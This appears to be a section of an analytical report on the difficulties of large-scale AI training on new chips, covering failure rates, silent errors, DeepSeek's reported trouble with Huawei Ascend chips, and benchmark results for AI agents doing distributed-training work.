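Chips can divide the work of training by processing different text, sharing the arithmetic of a single layer, or holding different layers and passing results to the next chip. Some models also contain many small networks called experts, which can sit on different chips, and each token uses only a few of them. Large runs combine several of these methods. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026) counts roughly 160 combinations for one model with experts on 64 GPUs, or about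 10,000 with other settings included. Only a small fraction of these fit in memory and run fast.

The right choice also changes with each hardware generation's memory and links, and communication can take a large share of the time. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a production model in which communication took 43.6% of the forward pass during training.

### Failures and useful training time

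Every chip has to finish its part of a step before the next step can begin, so a single failure can stop the whole job. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) notes that larger runs fail more often. Suppose each chip, with its share of cables and other equipment, fails once every five years on average. A job on 1,000 chips would fail about every 44 hours, and a job on 100,000 about every 26 minutes. A failure in one data exchange can also block others, and engineers have often seen only a timeout message with little information about the cause.

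Google measures the share of a training run's time that produces useful progress, excluding time lost to failures and recovery. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, that share was 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on TPU v4 chips at a smaller scale, and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p in more than one data centre.

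Google reported both figures itself, and both come from chips that it designed and had several generations of experience with. They also exclude time lost to slow kernels. A team in its first months on a new platform would probably do worse.

Some of what engineers learn about failures applies only to one cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 73 days of training on 63 machines with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Three of the machines accounted for more than half of the cases in which a machine had to be left out of a job. A model could not have learned this from its training data, however recent its cutoff. Like a newly hired engineer, it would need the cluster's records.

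### Errors that don't stop the run

A chip with a slight defect can return a wrong number without reporting an error. Google's Ironwood checks for such defects by repeating randomly chosen calculations in otherwise idle time slots and comparing the results. Google says this has found defective chips that passed every other test.

Software can also cause silent errors. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which an AI agent checks whether newly released models train correctly. The system found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks on B200 GPUs. In 32 of them, the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) kept falling even though the run trained or served the wrong model.

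Training can also become numerically unstable, meaning values grow until they no longer fit the number format. On a new chip, the cause could be the training method, a less precise format, a badly written kernel, a compiler bug or a faulty chip. These causes are hard to tell apart because small rounding differences are normal on any new chip.

Amazon's system deals with this by running one training step on the GPUs and again in a slower, more precise calculation on an ordinary processor. It then compares the corrections to the weights:

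1. It divides the size of the difference by the size of the precise result.
2. It measures how much two identical runs on the GPUs differ, and how much lower precision alone changes the reference calculation.
3. If the difference from step 1 is more than four times the larger of those two, the check fails.

For example, if identical runs differ by 0.2% and lower precision accounts for 0.5%, any difference above 2% counts as a fault. Applying the rule doesn't require knowledge of the chip, so a retained model could use it on hardware from 2032. But the rule requires a trusted reference and doesn't identify the cause of a fault. Wen and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning software in which half of the bugs between components appeared in a different component from the one that introduced them. A compiler bug might therefore look like a mistake in the model's code.

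### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had delayed its R2 model because of trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) relays the details, which came from three unnamed sources. After DeepSeek released R1 that January, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Ascend. DeepSeek ran into "persistent technical issues" during training, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the team couldn't complete a successful training run on the Huawei chips, even with Huawei engineers on site.

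None of these reports identifies a particular fault. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists general criticisms of Ascend, including unstable operation, links between chips that are slower than Nvidia's, and software that a Berkeley researcher said people consider inferior. Any of these could have ruined a long run, but they are outsiders' opinions of the product and don't show what went wrong with R2.

It is also unclear how much of its next model, V4, DeepSeek trained on Ascend. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* relays a Reuters report in which Huawei said its chips did part of the training for V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek didn't specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reports more broadly that DeepSeek said it used Ascend to train the model. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) describes a narrower claim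 in DeepSeek's technical report, that the company had verified on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware its method of dividing experts among chips.

Other groups have since post-trained V4 on Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports 800 steps on V4-Flash with 128 Ascend 910C chips and no skipped steps or invalid numbers. That run used at most about 840 million tokens, while pre-training a frontier model takes trillions. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports similar work on the larger V4-Pro with at least 1,000 chips. The chips can therefore run the backward pass of a very large model, but these jobs were far shorter than the one that reportedly failed. Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (June 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

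DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again by training its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a Chinese newspaper citing industry sources. If the plan succeeds, about two years will have passed since the R2 attempt. DeepSeek's engineers could presumably use AI models throughout that time, although the models of 2025 were much weaker than today's.

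According to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*, DeepSeek has also published Ascend versions of its libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between experts. Their interfaces are nearly the same as those of the Nvidia versions, so a model that knows only the Nvidia versions could write most of the calls correctly. The unfamiliar part would be the code inside the libraries.

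### Runs that their developers report as successful

Huawei had already reported large training runs on Ascend before the news about R2. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a run on 8,192 Ascend chips. With careful tuning, its useful calculations reached about 43% of the chips' combined peak speed. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% on about 6,000 chips, with stable training, for a mixture-of-experts model. The team used simulations to choose that model's design, which reduced the need for expensive experiments on the hardware.

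If these accounts are accurate, Ascend chips could support a large run in early 2025, and DeepSeek's trouble had a more specific cause. Huawei's staff could choose a model that suited the chip and ask the chip's designers about undocumented behaviour. DeepSeek had visiting engineers but probably wanted to keep its own model design and software. According to a report by the research group Epoch AI, cited by TechRadar, Huawei also sends engineers to Baidu and Tencent to help them move training code. Even large companies with experienced staff apparently need knowledge that isn't in the manuals. A team restarting training in breach of a pause could not ask for such visits.

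In a Western example of moving to a new platform, Google went from TPU v4 to TPU v5p between Gemini 1.0 and 2.5. It also trained at a larger scale, but the share of time spent on useful training fell by only four percentage points. Google kept its own compiler and a familiar chip design, so this was a much smaller change than moving from Nvidia to Ascend.

Training on AMD GPUs is a closer parallel to a change of supplier. Raina and colleagues at AMD report training speeds for a DeepSeek V3 model on 1,024 of the company's GPUs. They don't report training the model to completion, so their results show how fast the job ran but not whether it would have kept running for months.

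These cases can't show how often such moves fail, because newspapers report failures that delay famous models and companies publish runs that worked. A move that took six extra months and then succeeded might leave no public record. The evidence of failure at DeepSeek comes from unnamed sources, and the evidence of success at Huawei and Google comes from the companies that designed the chips.

### Why a retained model would find this harder to learn

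An agent can write a kernel, run it and get an error message within minutes, often on one chip. Meta's TritorX used about 400 chip-hours to finish most of a run covering hundreds of operators. A cluster of 10,000 chips uses that much chip time in under two and a half minutes.

Finding a fault on such a cluster can take far longer. Wen and colleagues cite one production platform where engineers needed 34.7 hours on average to diagnose a failure that had been passed to specialists. If 10,000 chips sat idle for that long, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, one diagnosis would cost about $700,000, so an agent couldn't try thousands of versions the way Amazon's kernel agent did.

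Some faults are also too rare to show up in a small test. Suppose a bug in the communication software appears once per 100,000 chip-hours:

| Chips in the test | Average time until the bug appears |
|---|---|
| 16 | 260 days |
| 128 | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 4 days |
| 10,000 | 10 hours |

A team that tested 128 chips for a day would have about a 3% chance of seeing the bug. In a real run on 10,000 chips, the team would see it more than twice a day. Bugs that occur only with thousands of chips would never appear in the smaller test.

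Little of this experience is public. *From Detection to Recovery* says that published evidence from the operation of training clusters is limited. A retained model would therefore start with few worked examples, even for chips that predate its cutoff. Most engineers outside the largest companies would have the same problem, so the lack of published evidence mainly favors people who have done the work themselves.

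### What logs and small tests can supply

Large clusters produce a lot of feedback, though, and some of it is easy to interpret. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that looks for the cause of a stopped job. It records which exchange of data each GPU is waiting for and follows the chain until it reaches the GPUs holding up the rest. If the job has only slowed down, the tool adds up how long each GPU spends in exchanges. The slow GPU usually has the lowest total, because it joins last and hardly waits.

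The analysis takes under five seconds, even with more than 32,000 GPUs. Its developers tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures. The method doesn't depend on the chip's instructions, so a retained model could use it on new hardware if the communication library recorded the same information.

Error logs can also help diagnose failures without AI. *GPUAlert* (Agarwal and Ekbal, 2026) uses fixed rules to sort failed training jobs by cause. On 12 kinds of failure reproduced on real hardware, the rules scored 0.997 out of 1. Sorting by exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, scored 0.133. A new chip would produce unfamiliar messages, so someone would have to update the rules. A model with the current manual could probably draft the updates. Rules like these can't help with silent errors, which leave no message.

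Small tests can predict the speed of a much larger job. Raina and colleagues time one layer of each type on as few as one GPU, then calculate the effect of communication between GPUs and simulate the order of the work. Their prediction for a job on 1,024 GPUs was within 4.7% of the measured speed. They also gave the predictions to an AI agent that searches for better settings. In under 30 minutes on a single machine, the agent found settings that made Mixtral 8×22B run 27% faster on 32 GPUs than AMD's published settings did.

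An agent could do the same on a chip released after its cutoff, because the search relies more on measurements than on what the agent learned in training. Someone would first have to measure the speed of the new links and describe the network accurately. Predictions of speed and memory use also don't cover hardware failures, such as a cable failing weeks into the run.

### Tests of agents on multi-chip work

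Only a few tests cover AI models' work on communication code, distributed training or cluster faults. *CommBench* tests communication code. In its 101 tasks, a model fills in missing parts of programs that move data between GPUs, within a machine and between machines. Ma and colleagues compared the results with code written by experts. The models received no documentation for the libraries they had to use.

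The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. In rows marked "same budget", the model got as many attempts as it could make for about the cost of one GPT-5.5 attempt.

| Model | Attempts | Correct | Correct and at least 95% of expert speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One | 57.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same budget | 66.3 | 45.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 33.7 | 20.8 |
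| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same budget | 61.4 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One | 19.8 | 12.9 |

Error messages and timings helped a lot with familiar libraries. With five attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate rose from 19.8% to 41.6%. But it never solved a task in MSCCL++, a specialised communication library. In one case, the model's first attempt left out the header files its code needed, and each of the next four named a different header file that didn't exist. As in the tests with Huawei's Cangjie language, the compiler could reject a wrong guess but couldn't supply the missing information, so a team with a new communication library would have to give the model the documentation.

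One task required a few instructions that Nvidia introduced with Hopper in 2022. All seven models failed it. Several got the instructions' format wrong, and others made synchronization errors, letting one group of threads read data before another had written it.

*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger changes to real training and inference software. In each of its 36 tasks, an agent had to reproduce a change that developers had made. The changes averaged about 1,800 lines in 17 files. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, completed 14 tasks, including 10 of the 19 for Megatron-LM, a framework for training across many GPUs. It averaged 44 minutes and about $5 per task. Each agent had one run per task on a machine with eight GPUs.

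Many of the failures would have been easy to miss. Of the 216 submissions from all six models, 102 passed the developers' own tests, but 33 of those failed extra tests that Deng and colleagues wrote. Some programs gave the right output but didn't save the memory or communication time that the change was meant to save. The agents wrote thousands of checks for their own code, but fewer than 2% of the ones Deng and colleagues examined measured memory, time or data traffic.

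Instructions based on these mistakes may have helped a little. They reminded agents to compare results with a simple calculation, check every function that calls the changed code, and measure resources. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 10 of the Megatron-LM tasks with the instructions and 8 without them, a difference small enough to be chance. If the effect is real, experienced engineers could write similar instructions before they retire or change jobs, and a retained model could use them years later.

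*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) had agents write distributed versions of small models for up to 16 GPUs in four machines. Qwen3.8-27B was given hints about AMD's communication library, and 8 of its 11 programs ran faster on 16 GPUs than PyTorch's distributed version. Programs by two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi-K2.7, ran at 0.2 to 0.5 times the speed of PyTorch's version. Most of the difference probably comes from the models, but the hints may have mattered too.

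Amazon's system comes closest to the work of keeping a training run correct. Its agent chooses which checks to run, proposes causes for failures and reruns parts of the job at a smaller scale. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the original records. A person approves the plan, decides on important changes and confirms every problem, so people and agents found the 61 problems together. The training configurations the system recommends use at most 128 GPUs. No published test has put an agent in charge of diagnosing a run on thousands of chips of a kind new to it.
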